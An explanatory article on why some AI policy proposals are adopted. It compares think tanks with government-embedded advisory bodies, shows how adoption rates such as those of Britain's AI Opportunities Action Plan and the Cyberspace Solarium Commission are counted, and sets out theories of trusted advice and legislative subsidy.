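# Think tanks and state-embedded policy bodies: what gets AI policy proposals adopted

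## What is a think tank, what is a state-embedded policy body, and what counts as adoption?

Governments receive proposals on how to regulate, fund or use artificial intelligence (AI) from many sources. Some come from think tanks, which are research organisations outside government that promote policies but cannot decide them. Others come from state-embedded policy bodies, which governments create, commission, fund or house, such as expert panels, statutory committees and units inside ministries. Officials and legislators act on only some of the proposals they receive, and political scientists have long suspected that an adviser close to government gets more proposals adopted than an equally good adviser further away.

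In *Foundations for the Future*, the AI policy researcher Charlotte Stix (2021) described four roles for institutions that governments might set up for AI. A coordinator brings together work that others are already doing, as the European Data Protection Board does for national data protection agencies. An analyser gathers and interprets information for decision-makers, as the European Commission's AI Watch does by monitoring AI research, industry and policy across the EU. A developer writes proposals. If an analyser reported that the EU had too few bodies able to certify AI systems, a developer would propose which institutions should certify them and how they could start soon. An investigator checks whether companies or governments follow existing rules, much as the European Court of Auditors checks EU spending. Stix expected real institutions to mix these roles.

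Stix wrote that the developer's political standing would give its solutions "a high probability of being adopted", and that this would set it apart from many think tanks.

Stix asserted this link without testing it. The article contains no adoption figures and does not compare a developer with a think tank, because Stix was describing an institution that someone might build. The only existing models Stix could point to were ministries, senior officials and the European Commission, which drafted the AI Act (the EU's main AI law) in house, and Stix wanted the developer to be more independent than these. If a high chance of adoption is also part of what makes a body a developer, then a body that governments routinely ignore is not a developer, and the claim cannot be false. To test the claim, we need definitions that let us recognise a body's standing without first looking at how many of its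 proposals succeeded.

### From independent institute to ministry unit

Scholars have never agreed on what a think tank is, as James McGann concluded in Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016). Much of the disagreement concerns independence. American and British writers have usually meant a private non-profit organisation, free of the state. But RAND, an American research institute that nearly everyone calls a think tank, gets almost all its funding from government contracts. Stone and Ladi (2017), in *Policy Analysis & Think Tanks In Comparative Perspective*, add that in Europe and Asia, and above all in China, it is not unusual for think tanks to be semi-governmental agencies or units within government. McGann therefore counted bodies affiliated with a government, a party or a university, so long as they are permanent, and excluded ad hoc commissions.

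McGann's definition is sensible for counting the world's think tanks, but much less useful for comparing outsiders with insiders, because it covers both. For that comparison, a think tank is better defined narrowly, as an organisation outside government that researches and promotes policy but cannot itself decide it. A state-embedded body is a policy body that a government created, commissioned, funds or houses, and whose task the government sets. A research institute that takes a public grant but chooses its own subjects is therefore still a think tank. If the same institute answers a ministry's question under contract, it is closer to a state-embedded body for the length of that contract.

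Most real bodies fall somewhere along a range, and AI policy has examples from the whole of it:

- An independent institute chooses its own questions. The Brookings Institution in Washington is one; for Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, its researchers compared the leaders of a federal AI council under Presidents Biden and Trump.
- Other institutes depend on government grants and contracts but do not belong to the government's formal structure. McGann put the Wilson Center in this class in 2016, and its more recent work includes a review of US federal AI policy, Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*.
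- A commissioned panel is a temporary group of outside experts whom a government asks to report on a set question, like the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI.
- A statutory body owes its existence to an act of the legislature and usually has members from outside government. The US National AI Advisory Committee is an example.
- A unit inside a ministry consists of officials. The US Commerce Department has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests new AI models.

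Positions on this range can change quickly. In October 2026 the US administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by the news site The Information.

Countries also use different kinds of advisory body. Schulz, Bressers and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Advisory Systems in Different Political-Administrative Regimes*, reported around 400 in Germany, most of them permanent. The Netherlands abolished many of its permanent bodies in a 1997 reform, kept 26, and then made heavy use of temporary commissions. Sweden appoints commissions of inquiry at the start of the policy process. A permanent council can build on its earlier advice over years, whereas a temporary commission dissolves once it has reported, so its members may no longer be there when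 officials decide what to do with the report.

### Location and control

John Halligan, a political scientist, proposed in 1995 a way of sorting advisers that does not depend on what they call themselves. Halligan asked where an adviser sits, inside or outside government, and how much control the government has over that adviser. Craft and Howlett (2013), in *The dual dynamics of policy advisory systems*, reprinted the resulting table, which in shortened form looks like this:

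| Location | High government control | Low government control |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Senior departmental advisers; central strategy units | Statutory appointments |
| Elsewhere inside government | Ministers' offices; temporary advisory units | Permanent advisory units; statutory authorities |
| Outside government | Companies and non-governmental organisations on contract | Trade unions; interest groups; community groups |

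Each of the five AI bodies fits into a different cell. CAISSI belongs at the top left, the European expert group belongs with the temporary units in the middle left, and the US advisory committee belongs with the permanent and statutory bodies in the middle right. Under McGann's classification, the Wilson Center goes at the bottom left. Halligan did not list independent think tanks by name, but Brookings clearly belongs at the bottom right.

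"Closer to government" can mean that an organization is part of government or that government has more control over its work, and the two do not always go together. An institute on contract is outside government, but the agency that pays it may choose its subject, its deadline and whether anyone else reads the result. A statutory committee is inside government but may be much freer. A finding about one kind of closeness therefore may not hold for the other.

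The sorting also takes judgement. Craft and Howlett's version of the table puts the US Congress and the British House of Commons inside government, while the version that Schulz and colleagues printed puts both outside. Presumably the placement depends on whether "government" means the whole state or only ministers and their departments.

Craft and Howlett explain that Halligan's scheme assumes insiders have more influence than outsiders over what governments decide, because governments can control insiders more easily. They doubt that this still holds, now that so much advice comes from outside government. Stix's claim resembles the older view, but Stix wrote about standing rather than location.

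### Political standing and access

Political standing is a body's recognised position, based on law, mandate or reputation, that leads decision-makers to expect to act on its proposals. The law can give a body strong standing. Schulz and colleagues note that in some countries a government must respond to the advice it receives or show how it has used it. Reputation takes longer to build, and they cite work suggesting that long-established advisory bodies have more influence than new ones.

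Access is the ability to reach decision-makers before they decide. A think tank scholar who can call a minister the evening before a cabinet meeting has access, even if no law mentions the think tank and the minister feels no obligation to follow the scholar's advice.

The US National AI Advisory Committee is nearly the reverse case. Few advisory bodies have a stronger formal position. Congress called for the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, provides its management support. According to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, the committee advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates federal work on AI, on subjects ranging from American competitiveness to the AI workforce and legal rights.

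In January 2025, the committee voted for ten AI priorities for the new Trump administration, FedScoop reported. One was to fully staff and fund the National AI Initiative Office, the office the committee exists to advise, according to MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump*. The members wrote that they looked forward to meeting with the administration. The committee had no meetings scheduled when NIST updated its page on 22 July 2026.

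An empty public calendar is weak evidence that no private conversations took place, and individual members may well have had some. The case also shows that "standing" is ambiguous, because Congress can require a committee to give advice but cannot make a president expect to follow it. This committee has the legal role, but it is doubtful that the president expects to follow its advice.

In October 2026, Trump announced a task force on AI called the "Super Intelligence Force". It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff (AP, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026), and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Such a group hardly has to seek access, because several of its members already run parts of the government that would carry out its proposals.

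### The five stages of adoption

Adoption means that decision-makers use a proposal, though they can do so to very different degrees. We can separate five stages: decision-makers accept the proposal, enact or order it, fund it, carry it out, and still have it in force at a later date.

Suppose a commissioned panel proposes a rule requiring AI companies to report serious accidents to a national office within three days. The minister publishes a reply accepting the proposal, perhaps only "in principle". The process can easily end there, because a favourable reply takes little effort and is not binding.

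If the minister goes further, the rule has to become a legal duty. Parliament may pass it, or the minister may already have the power to order it. Parliament may also run out of time before an election, or pass a weaker rule that covers only AI in hospitals and allows thirty days. If it passes the weaker rule, someone has to judge whether parliament enacted the panel's proposal or a different one.

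Next the office needs money so that the ministry can hire staff, publish a form and read the reports. Without it, companies are required to send reports that nobody will read. Even with funding, the ministry may fail to find qualified people or to pursue companies that send nothing. And even if the office runs well, a new government may repeal the rule three years later, or leave it on the books and quietly close the office, which is harder for an outsider to notice.

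Not every proposal goes through all five stages. A ministry can make a small change out of its existing budget, with no new law and no public reply. Completing all five stages also doesn't prove that the panel had any effect, since the minister may have intended the rule all along.

The stages of adoption can be far apart in practice. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting federal AI requirements. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), ten agencies agreed and three more agreed at least in part. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations. GAO reported agreement by agency and implementation by recommendation, so these figures don't give the exact share of accepted recommendations that were carried out. The gap is still wide,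 even though existing laws and orders already required most of what GAO recommended.

The same report contains an example of the last stage. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI with more than 100 requirements for federal agencies, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Anyone who counted the proposals behind that order as adopted in December 2024 would have had to revise the count within weeks. A proposal can also survive in part. The White House budget office replaced its earlier guidance on agencies' use of AI with a new memorandum in April 2025, and a replacement can keep some of the earlier text.

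An adoption rate is the share of a body's proposals that reach a stated stage by a stated date. If a government accepts eight of a body's ten proposals, enacts five, funds four, carries out two and keeps one in force, the body's adoption rate is 80 per cent counting acceptances but 10 per cent counting only proposals still in force. Comparing this rate with a think tank's is useful only if both measure the same stage. Stix did not say which stage a developer's proposals would probably reach, and a high chance of acceptance is a much weaker claim than a high chance that an agency will carry a proposal out.

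The total number of proposals can also be hard to establish. Think tanks that want public attention publish their proposals, including those that fail. Institutes that work on contract often cannot, because many of their studies become public only if the agency that paid for them agrees, according to McGann's Brookings chapter. The Congressional Research Service, which works exclusively for the US Congress, gives members confidential analysis. If a larger share of failed proposals goes unpublished at state-embedded bodies than at think tanks, the state-embedded bodies' adoption rates will look higher than they are.

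Adoption rates can also be unfair to think tanks because, as Stone and Ladi point out, much of their work aims to change the climate of opinion over many years, not the wording of a particular bill. An institute that spends a decade persuading officials that AI accidents need a reporting system may have no adopted proposal to its name when a government panel recommends such a system and the minister accepts it.

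## How often do governments adopt what advisers propose?

Few governments or advisers count how many proposals are adopted, and those that do rarely count the same thing. One unusually complete record in AI policy comes from Britain, where the government replied to each of an adviser's 50 recommendations and reported a year later how many it had acted on.

### Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan

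Within days of winning the July 2024 general election, Keir Starmer's government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a plan for making the most of AI. Because the government commissioned the plan and set its subject, it counts as state-embedded advice, although Clifford was its only named author. The UK government published its official reply, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), on 13 January 2025, the day Starmer endorsed the plan.

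Ministers agreed with 47 of the 50 recommendations, or 94 per cent. They partially agreed with two, one on a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI and the other on using the immigration system to attract graduates of leading AI universities. The remaining recommendation was to loosen the rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works that AI companies rely on to train models. The government replied only that it had launched a consultation.

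"Agree" covered promises of very different strength. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology answered six of Clifford's seven recommendations on data by saying it would "explore how it will take forward this recommendation". In seven more cases the department agreed but promised only to explore, consider or "scope" something. Excluding these 13 leaves 34 accepted recommendations, or 68 per cent of the total.

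Ministers also weakened some of the proposals they accepted. Clifford proposed requiring all regulators to publish annual reports on how they had enabled AI innovation. The government agreed, but said it would request the reports rather than require them, and only from regulators with significant AI activities.

In January 2026 ministers reported in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress update, that they had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions", or 76 per cent. The government had made these commitments in its reply the year before, and they were sometimes smaller than what Clifford had recommended. A department that promised to explore an idea could explore it, drop it and still have met its commitment. At least four of the 38 must be outside the 34 actions that the government had accepted more firmly, though this alone doesn't show that it did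 little about those four.

Some of the government's vaguest replies led to clear results. Clifford proposed a headhunting team able to compete with top AI companies for staff, and the government said it would "consider how this could be achieved". A year later it had such a team, with recruiters from companies including Google DeepMind. Clifford also asked for guidelines on releasing government data for use in AI. The department promised to explore the idea and then published the guidelines.

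The AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows the opposite pattern. Clifford had asked the government to keep supporting the institute and help it grow. Ministers agreed, and also said they intended to make it a statutory body and would consult on legislation for the most powerful models. By January 2026 they had given the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, £240 million. It had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 models. The update doesn't mention a statutory body or a bill on powerful models. Clifford's proposal therefore succeeded, but two additions the government made to it had yet to appear. Measuring adoption by recommendations could therefore give a different result from measuring it by government commitments.

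The government did worse on regulation than on the plan as a whole. The law firm Lewis Silkin noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation and had done no work on reforming text and data mining. If the firm meant the plan's section on regulation, safety and assurance, the government met four of its eight recommendations, compared with 34 of the other 42 (81 per cent). Lewis Silkin suspected that American reluctance to regulate AI had discouraged other governments, including Britain's, from passing binding AI laws. This may well be right about legislation, but Clifford's recommendations on regulation mostly concerned funding, guidance and trial schemes, which Britain could have pursued regardless of US policy.

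Clifford also recommended setting up "AI Growth Zones", areas with better access to electricity and easier planning approval, so that companies could build data centres faster. The government accepted the recommendation in January 2025. A year later it had designated five zones, allotted £5 million to each and reported £28.2 billion of investment, but it still listed bringing the zones "from designation to delivery" among the work ahead. Whether the proposal counts as carried out depends on whether the aim was to create zones or to have working data centres in them.

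Some proposals cannot reach the later stages within a year. Clifford proposed expanding public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030. The government accepted the proposal, committed £2 billion and started the work, switching on a new supercomputer in Bristol in July 2025. Nobody can say before 2030 whether the country reached the target. It is also too early to say how much of the plan a different government would keep.

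### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission provides a longer record. Congress created it to find a strategy for defending the country in cyberspace, and its members included serving legislators such as Senator Angus King. (Congress also set up a National Security Commission on AI.) The Solarium Commission made 82 recommendations in March 2020. Congress later told it to review their implementation every year, so there are five counts of how many had been implemented.

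Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, gives all five:

| Year of count | Fully implemented | Nearing implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22.0% | 13.4% |
| 2022 | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| 2023 | 40.2% | 28.0% |
| 2024 | 47.6% | 31.7% |
| 2025 | 35.4% | 34.1% |

The share of the commission's recommendations that were fully implemented more than doubled in three years, then fell for the first time. The number fell from 39 in 2024 to 29 in 2025. Someone who evaluated the commission in its first year would have found four-fifths of its proposals unfinished, and someone who stopped in 2024 would have missed the decline.

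Ma counts a recommendation as implemented if Congress has passed it in a law, the president has issued it as an order, or the government has taken "other definitive action". This is roughly the second stage of adoption. Under a strict reading, a recommendation would lose that status only if someone repealed the law or withdrew the order, but many of the setbacks Ma describes are cuts to money and staff.

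The clearest case is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and which the commission had asked the government to strengthen. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting its budget by nearly 17 per cent, though a House committee approved a cut of only 5 per cent. About a third of the agency's workforce had left by October, according to Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in ‘unprecedented setback’*. CISA still exists and Congress has not repealed the laws behind it, but the agency is weaker than the commission wanted.

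Other proposals failed at the last stage. The commission recommended strengthening the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which combined intelligence on cyberattacks. The Biden administration re-established the center in fiscal 2022. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that it would close.

A law can protect an office's existence better than its ability to act. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the commission's best-known proposals, in the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. The office has survived a change of president, and the Senate confirmed its third director in August 2025. But the director can only review agencies' planned cybersecurity spending, not change it. Congress also wrote the State Department's cyber bureau into law in 2022, but the department later reorganised it, scattering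 its experts and reducing its resources.

This count comes from CSC 2.0, the original commission's successor project at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. CSC 2.0 also campaigns for the recommendations it assesses, so it has a stake in the result. One would expect it to grade generously, since a high rate makes the commission look successful. It could also gain from a low rate, which supports its argument that Congress should restore the lost money and staff. The fall in 2025 is still credible because it reflects public decisions, such as closing offices and cutting budgets.

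### Auditors, parliamentary committees and a think tank

The federal auditor GAO has followed up on its recommendations for decades. It used to publish the share that agencies or Congress had implemented four years after GAO made them, which was about three-quarters in the early 2020s. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025, the office now allows five years. The extra year will probably raise the rate somewhat even if agencies behave as before.

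Three-quarters is a high adoption rate for so many proposals. GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal 2025 and, according to its November 2026 summary, another 1,173 in fiscal 2026. Auditors who work on this scale often ask for modest things, such as a missing inventory, a written procedure, or action on an overdue deadline, and agencies find many of these requests easy to grant.

GAO makes fewer recommendations to Congress. It has made more than 1,150 since 2000, and nearly a quarter were still unresolved in April 2026, according to FEDmanager's article *GAO*. The rest were not necessarily carried out, because GAO also closes recommendations that have become out of date.

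These figures depend heavily on how long governments have had to act. After 19 months, agencies had implemented 11 per cent of the 35 AI recommendations GAO made in December 2023, far below the office's usual four-year rate. Some of the gap may be specific to AI, since agencies were short of expertise and the rules changed with the president, but they also had less than half as long to act. GAO has since reported that agencies acted on recommendations about AI oversight during fiscal 2026, without saying how many.

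Governments adopt a smaller share of what parliamentary committees propose. Meghan Benton and Meg Russell's *Assessing the Impact of Parliamentary Oversight Committees* (2013) covers seven select committees of the British House of Commons from 1997 to 2010. Select committees are groups of MPs who examine the work of government departments. The government accepted about 40 per cent of their recommendations and implemented a similar share. About a third of the calls for large changes succeeded, a lower rate than for small ones. Benton and Russell were academics with no proposals of their own at stake, so theirs is the most trustworthy of these counts. The committees are part of the state, but they choose their own subjects and often criticise ministers, so they resemble independent critics more than commissioned advisers.

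Think tanks have published much less. The best-known figures come from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington that publishes lists of proposals for incoming presidents under the title *Mandate for Leadership*. In January 2018, a year into Donald Trump's first term, Heritage said the administration had embraced 64 per cent of its 334 recommendations. It has made a similar claim about Ronald Reagan's first year, putting the figure at about 60 per cent of the roughly 2,000 proposals in the 1981 edition.

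Heritage did the counting itself, and its standard in 2018 was generous. It counted a recommendation if the administration had put it in the president's budget, carried it out through regulatory guidance, or was considering it for action. A president's budget is only a request to Congress, which often ignores large parts of it, and an administration can reject a proposal after considering it. The 64 per cent therefore includes proposals that had not completed even the first stage of adoption. It is better evidence that Heritage and the administration agreed about policy than that the administration had carried out two-thirds of the list.

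For comparison, of the 1,136 AI bills before US state legislatures in 2025, 136 (12 per cent) became law that year, even though a legislator had sponsored every one. This rate is a poor estimate of what advisers should expect, because a recommendation to a ministry may need only one official's approval, whereas a bill needs majorities and usually a governor's signature. Legislators also introduce some bills to make a point, with little hope of passing them.

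### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Put side by side, the figures seem to favour advisers close to government:

| Proposals | Who counted | What counted as success | After how long | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford's plan (50) | The British government | Ministers wrote "Agree" | Same day | 94% |
| Clifford's plan (50) | The British government | Government met its commitment | 1 year | 76% |
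| GAO, all subjects | GAO | Agencies or Congress acted | 4 years | About 75% |
| Heritage, 2016–17 lists (334) | Heritage | In the budget, in guidance or under consideration | 1 year | 64% |
| Solarium Commission (82) | Its successor project | Law, order or other definitive action | About 4 years, then 5 | 48%, then 35% |
| Select committees | Academic researchers | Government implemented it | Varied | About 40% |
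| GAO on AI (35) | GAO | Agencies acted | 19 months | 11% |

The table doesn't reliably rank these bodies. GAO appears both near the top and at the bottom, with the same legal position and methods in each case. Heritage, the only independent think tank in the table, ranks above a commission that includes legislators, but Heritage credited itself with proposals that officials were only considering.

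These counts all treat easy and hard proposals alike. The Solarium Commission asked the executive branch for an updated cyber strategy, which a president can order alone. It also asked each chamber of Congress to create a single committee for cybersecurity, which would take power away from the chairs of existing committees. Ma found that after five years Congress had "no appetite" for this. Both requests count equally among the commission's 82 recommendations. An adviser could raise their adoption rate by dropping the harder requests, but the advice would be less ambitious. Benton and Russell avoided part of this problem by recording how large a change each recommendation called for, and other researchers could do the same.

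Disagreements about which recommendations count as adopted change the rate more when the list is short. Each of Clifford's recommendations accounts for two percentage points, so a disagreement about five of them would move the rate from 76 per cent to 66 or 86 per cent. Clifford could also have divided the same plan into 30 recommendations or 80. The six data proposals that received identical replies might reasonably have been one proposal, and the government's promise to explore them would then have counted once instead of six times.

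Whether advisers assess their own success matters most when their proposals are partly adopted. The European Commission, which makes yearly recommendations to EU countries on the rule of law, found that governments had fully or partly implemented 47 per cent of those from 2025. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group known as Liberties, found that governments had not fully implemented at least 96 per cent, according to UA.News' *Liberties says 96% of EU rule-of-law recommendations remain unimplemented*. Liberties also found no progress or only limited progress on 54 per cent, which leaves 46 per cent with more progress, close to the Commission's 47. The two therefore seem to agree about what governments did but not about whether to count partial reforms.

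Even people who count carefully can overstate their results. Ma writes that "more than three-quarters" of the Solarium Commission's 116 recommendations, including those from later papers, are fully implemented or nearing implementation. The chart in the same report shows 42 implemented and 37 nearing implementation, or 68 per cent in total.

Partial success is hard to score even without bias. GAO recommended that Congress make permanent a government centre for detecting fraud in pandemic spending. In 2025 Congress extended the centre for nine years instead. GAO lists this among its effects on legislation, which is fair because nine more years is much closer to permanence than closure would have been. But Congress did not do what GAO had asked, so a strict scorer would count this as a failure, a lenient one would count it as a success, and a third might give it half a point.

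Vague proposals are easier to call successful. Clifford recommended that the government "procure smartly" from AI companies, and the department agreed, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that it had failed to do so. When an adviser recommends funding a named institute with a stated sum by a stated date, people can see whether the government did it, so precise proposals carry a greater risk of public failure.

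A loose grading scale can make adoption look more common than it is. The European Commission (2026) reviewed 58 recommendations on EU digital policy and graded progress on them as "no, limited, notable, or significant". It accepted the adoption of strategies as evidence of progress, as well as new funding and legislation. A country can therefore get credit for adopting a strategy without funding it or passing a law.

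Even think tanks that publish their proposals rarely gather them in one list. An institute may issue hundreds of reports and blog posts over several years, and when a government adopts one idea, the institute announces it. The proposals that weren't adopted stay scattered across its website, so readers can't tell whether a page of successes represents half of the institute's proposals or one in a hundred. *Mandate for Leadership* is unusual because Heritage fixed its list of proposals before it knew what the president would do.

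The list of proposals can also change between counts. According to Liberties, 96 per cent of the rule-of-law recommendations that the European Commission issued in 2026 repeated earlier ones. A body that repeats its failed proposals every year will fill each new list with difficult cases. If it drops them instead, its adoption rate will rise even though governments have done nothing new.

A fair test of whether closeness to government helps get proposals adopted would compare complete lists of proposals from think tanks and state-embedded bodies that advised the same government on the same subject in the same years. Independent researchers would sort the proposals by difficulty, decide in advance what each stage of adoption requires, and check again after a change of government. Benton and Russell showed that outsiders can do much of this for parliamentary committees. The published rates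 for think tanks and commissioned advisers don't yet meet that standard, and differences in counting alone could easily produce a gap of ten or twenty percentage points between two bodies.

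## Why would closeness to decision-makers help a proposal?

There are good theoretical reasons to expect that closeness to government helps a proposal, although the published adoption rates can't show whether it does. Decision-makers may trust a close adviser more than a distant one. They may lack the time to write policy and so use text that someone they know has already written. A close adviser may also learn earlier than others what the government is about to decide. Each reason depends on a different kind of closeness, and only some of these kinds require a position inside government.

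### Trust in advice

Decision-makers often cannot check what an adviser tells them, so they have to consider what the adviser wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model of this problem. In the model, an adviser knows something the decision-maker does not and sends a message about it. The decision-maker then chooses an action that affects them both. The adviser can send any message without direct penalty, and the two want somewhat different things.

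Suppose a minister has to set the budget of a new AI inspectorate between zero and £100 million. Only the minister's adviser knows which amount would best serve the minister's aims, and the adviser always wants £10 million more. If the minister believed every figure, the adviser would add £10 million to the true one. The minister would expect this and subtract £10 million, so the adviser would add £20 million instead, and so on. The minister therefore cannot trust any exact figure the adviser gives.

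The minister can still believe the adviser if the adviser reports only a range. If every amount is equally likely to be the right one, and the harm to both people from a wrong budget grows with the square of the error, the adviser can credibly report whether the right amount is above or below £30 million. The minister will then choose the middle of the reported range, either £15 million or £65 million. If the right amount is exactly £30 million, the adviser would like £40 million, which is £25 million from both budgets. The adviser prefers the lower budget if the right amount is below £30 million and the higher budget if it is above, so the adviser has no reason to lie about the range.

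An adviser who wanted only £1 million extra could credibly distinguish as many as seven ranges. One who wanted £25 million extra could not credibly report anything. Crawford and Sobel proved a more general version of this result: under certain assumptions, advice can carry more information when the adviser's preferences are closer to the decision-maker's. (Part of their original proof was wrong, but Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, corrected it and confirmed the theorem that such ranges exist.)

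Many policy decisions are closer to a yes-or-no choice. Suppose a policy has a 40 per cent chance of being good. A minister who adopts it gains 1 if it is good and loses 1 if it is bad. Without advice, the minister would reject it, because adopting it would lose 0.2 on average. An adviser has evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether the policy is good or bad.

Of 100 such policies, 40 are good and 60 are bad. A neutral adviser says yes to 32 of the good ones and 12 of the bad ones. A "yes" therefore raises the chance that the policy is good to 32 out of 44, or about 73 per cent, and the minister adopts it.

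Now suppose the adviser wants the policy adopted and half the time says yes regardless of the evidence. The adviser then says yes to 36 of the good policies and 36 of the bad ones, so a "yes" means only a 50 per cent chance that the policy is good, which leaves the minister indifferent. If the adviser says yes regardless of the evidence more than half the time, the minister does better to ignore the advice.

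| How often the adviser says yes regardless | Chance the policy is good after "yes" | Chance it is good after "no" | Average gain from following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 73% | 14% | 0.20 |
| A quarter of the time | 59% | 14% | 0.10 |
| Half the time | 50% | 14% | 0 |
| Three-quarters of the time | 44% | 14% | −0.10 |

The chance after a "no" stays the same because the biased adviser says "no" less often, but still only when the evidence is unfavourable. This is why people find advice persuasive when it goes against the adviser's known leaning. If an AI company's trade association says that a proposed subsidy for its members would be wasted, a minister has no reason to discount the warning.

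In this example the "no" doesn't change the decision, because the minister would have rejected the policy anyway. A "no" matters more to a minister who already favours the policy. If the policy has a 60 per cent chance of being good, the minister will adopt it without advice and gain 0.2 on average. A "no" from the enthusiastic adviser would lower the chance to 27 per cent, and the minister would drop the policy. Following this adviser raises the average gain to 0.3. An equally biased sceptic, who says no regardless half the time, doesn't raise the same minister's average gain. The sceptic's "no" lowers the chance only to 50 per cent, and a "yes" confirms the existing plan.

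A minister who leans towards a policy can therefore have a good reason to consult people who lean the same way. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that under some conditions a rational decision-maker should choose advice that favours their existing view, even if other advice is just as easy to get. In the example, a neutral adviser would be better still, with an average gain of 0.4, but neutral advisers may be hard to find.

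Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy and also argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can provide a warning that a neutral adviser cannot. This doesn't follow from the figures above, where a "no" is equally informative from either adviser. It could be true if the biased adviser objected only to serious problems. A "no" would then indicate stronger evidence than a "no" from someone who also objects to small ones.

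Shared preferences also have a drawback. According to *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009), the information a sufficiently biased policymaker receives will take on the policymaker's bias. An adviser and a minister who agree about everything can trust each other completely and both be wrong.

None of this requires the adviser to work for the government. Trust depends on whether the adviser and the decision-maker want similar things, and whether the decision-maker knows it. The same numbers apply if the minister doesn't know the adviser well. Suppose the minister thinks the adviser is equally likely to be neutral or to be an advocate who always says yes. A "yes" again leaves the minister only 50 per cent confident in the proposal. But a single "no" would prove that the adviser is neutral, and the minister could then be 73 per cent confident in any proposal that later gets a "yes".

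Inside advisers have more chances to build such a record, because officials often ask for their advice and see how it turns out. They may also avoid a cause of suspicion, such as dependence on a corporate donor. But insiders have interests too. A government testing unit would gain staff and money if ministers accepted its recommendation for more testing. A new government may also distrust a committee that its opponents appointed. A think tank with a long record of unwelcome but accurate advice could well be more trusted than either.

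### Drafting help

A proposal can also fail because the people who agree with it have no time to work on it. Hall and Deardorff (2006) developed this idea in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* to explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on members of the US Congress who already agree with them. This would make little sense if their main purpose were to change minds.

Buying votes is not a convincing explanation either. Hall and Deardorff cite an estimate that farm groups increased their campaign contributions by only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 during the 1990 debate. Congressional offices also regularly invite think tanks such as the Cato Institute to testify, although few of them have an affiliated fund that contributes to campaigns.

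Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly subsidise legislators with analysis, political information and labour. Legislators want to make progress on many issues but have limited staff, time and knowledge, whereas a lobbyist specialises in a few issues. The lobbyist helps a legislator who already shares the same aim to get more done on it, without either having to persuade or pay the other.

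The model treats a legislator's working time as economists treat a household's income. Suppose an office spends 20 of its 100 hours a month on an AI bill, and a think tank saves it ten hours by writing a speech. If the legislator's priorities stay the same, only two of those ten hours will go to the AI bill. An office that already spent 60 of its 100 hours on AI would put six of them into the bill. Specialists therefore get more for their effort by helping their strongest allies.

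Usually, though, the office benefits from the help only if it also does some of the work. Suppose the think tank offers an hour of drafting for every hour that a staff member spends on the bill. Each staff hour now produces twice as much progress on AI, so the legislator may tell the staff member to put other work aside. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, in which the recipient must put in some of its own money to receive any. Matched help increases work on the shared aim more than a gift of time does, though sometimes the office does less on other issues as a result.

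Drafting help affects which of the many things a legislator would like to do get done. It cannot convert opponents, and nobody would want to give an opponent free staff time. Hall and Deardorff think lobbyists will try persuasion when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote will probably decide the matter, and the result is in doubt. They consider this combination fairly uncommon, since much of the work on a bill takes place in committees or in private.

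Other researchers have applied the idea beyond the writing of bills. Hall and Miler (2008) argued that lobbyists also subsidise legislators who want to challenge decisions by government agencies. In a study of trade policy, Serlin and You (2026) note that much of the evidence on how lobbying works conflicts with the view that it is an exchange of favours, and take up the subsidy theory as an alternative.

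Some of the best evidence comes from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that brings companies and state legislators together to write "model bills". Legislators can introduce these bills in their own states with few changes. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he would "disguise them a little bit" and declare them his own. ALEC also answers research questions and finds witnesses for hearings.

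*Who Passes Business's “Model Bills”?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) uses a leaked internal record to find out who relied on this help. ALEC counted 231 enactments of its bills in 1995. States whose legislators had less time and money for policy work enacted more of these bills. The paper's statistical model predicts 14 enactments where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most. It also predicts eight enactments in the most conservative legislatures and three in the most liberal.

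Hertel-Fernandez then examined 1,236 legislators in ten states, using committee leadership posts as a measure of access to staff and expertise. Legislators with no such post would take about 17 per cent of the bills they sponsored from ALEC, compared with 7 per cent for those with three or more posts. The difference was much larger among the most conservative legislators, at 35 per cent against 10, and there was no clear difference among the most liberal. The subsidy theory predicts this pattern, because a shortage of staff makes a legislator more likely to accept help but doesn't make a liberal want a conservative bill.

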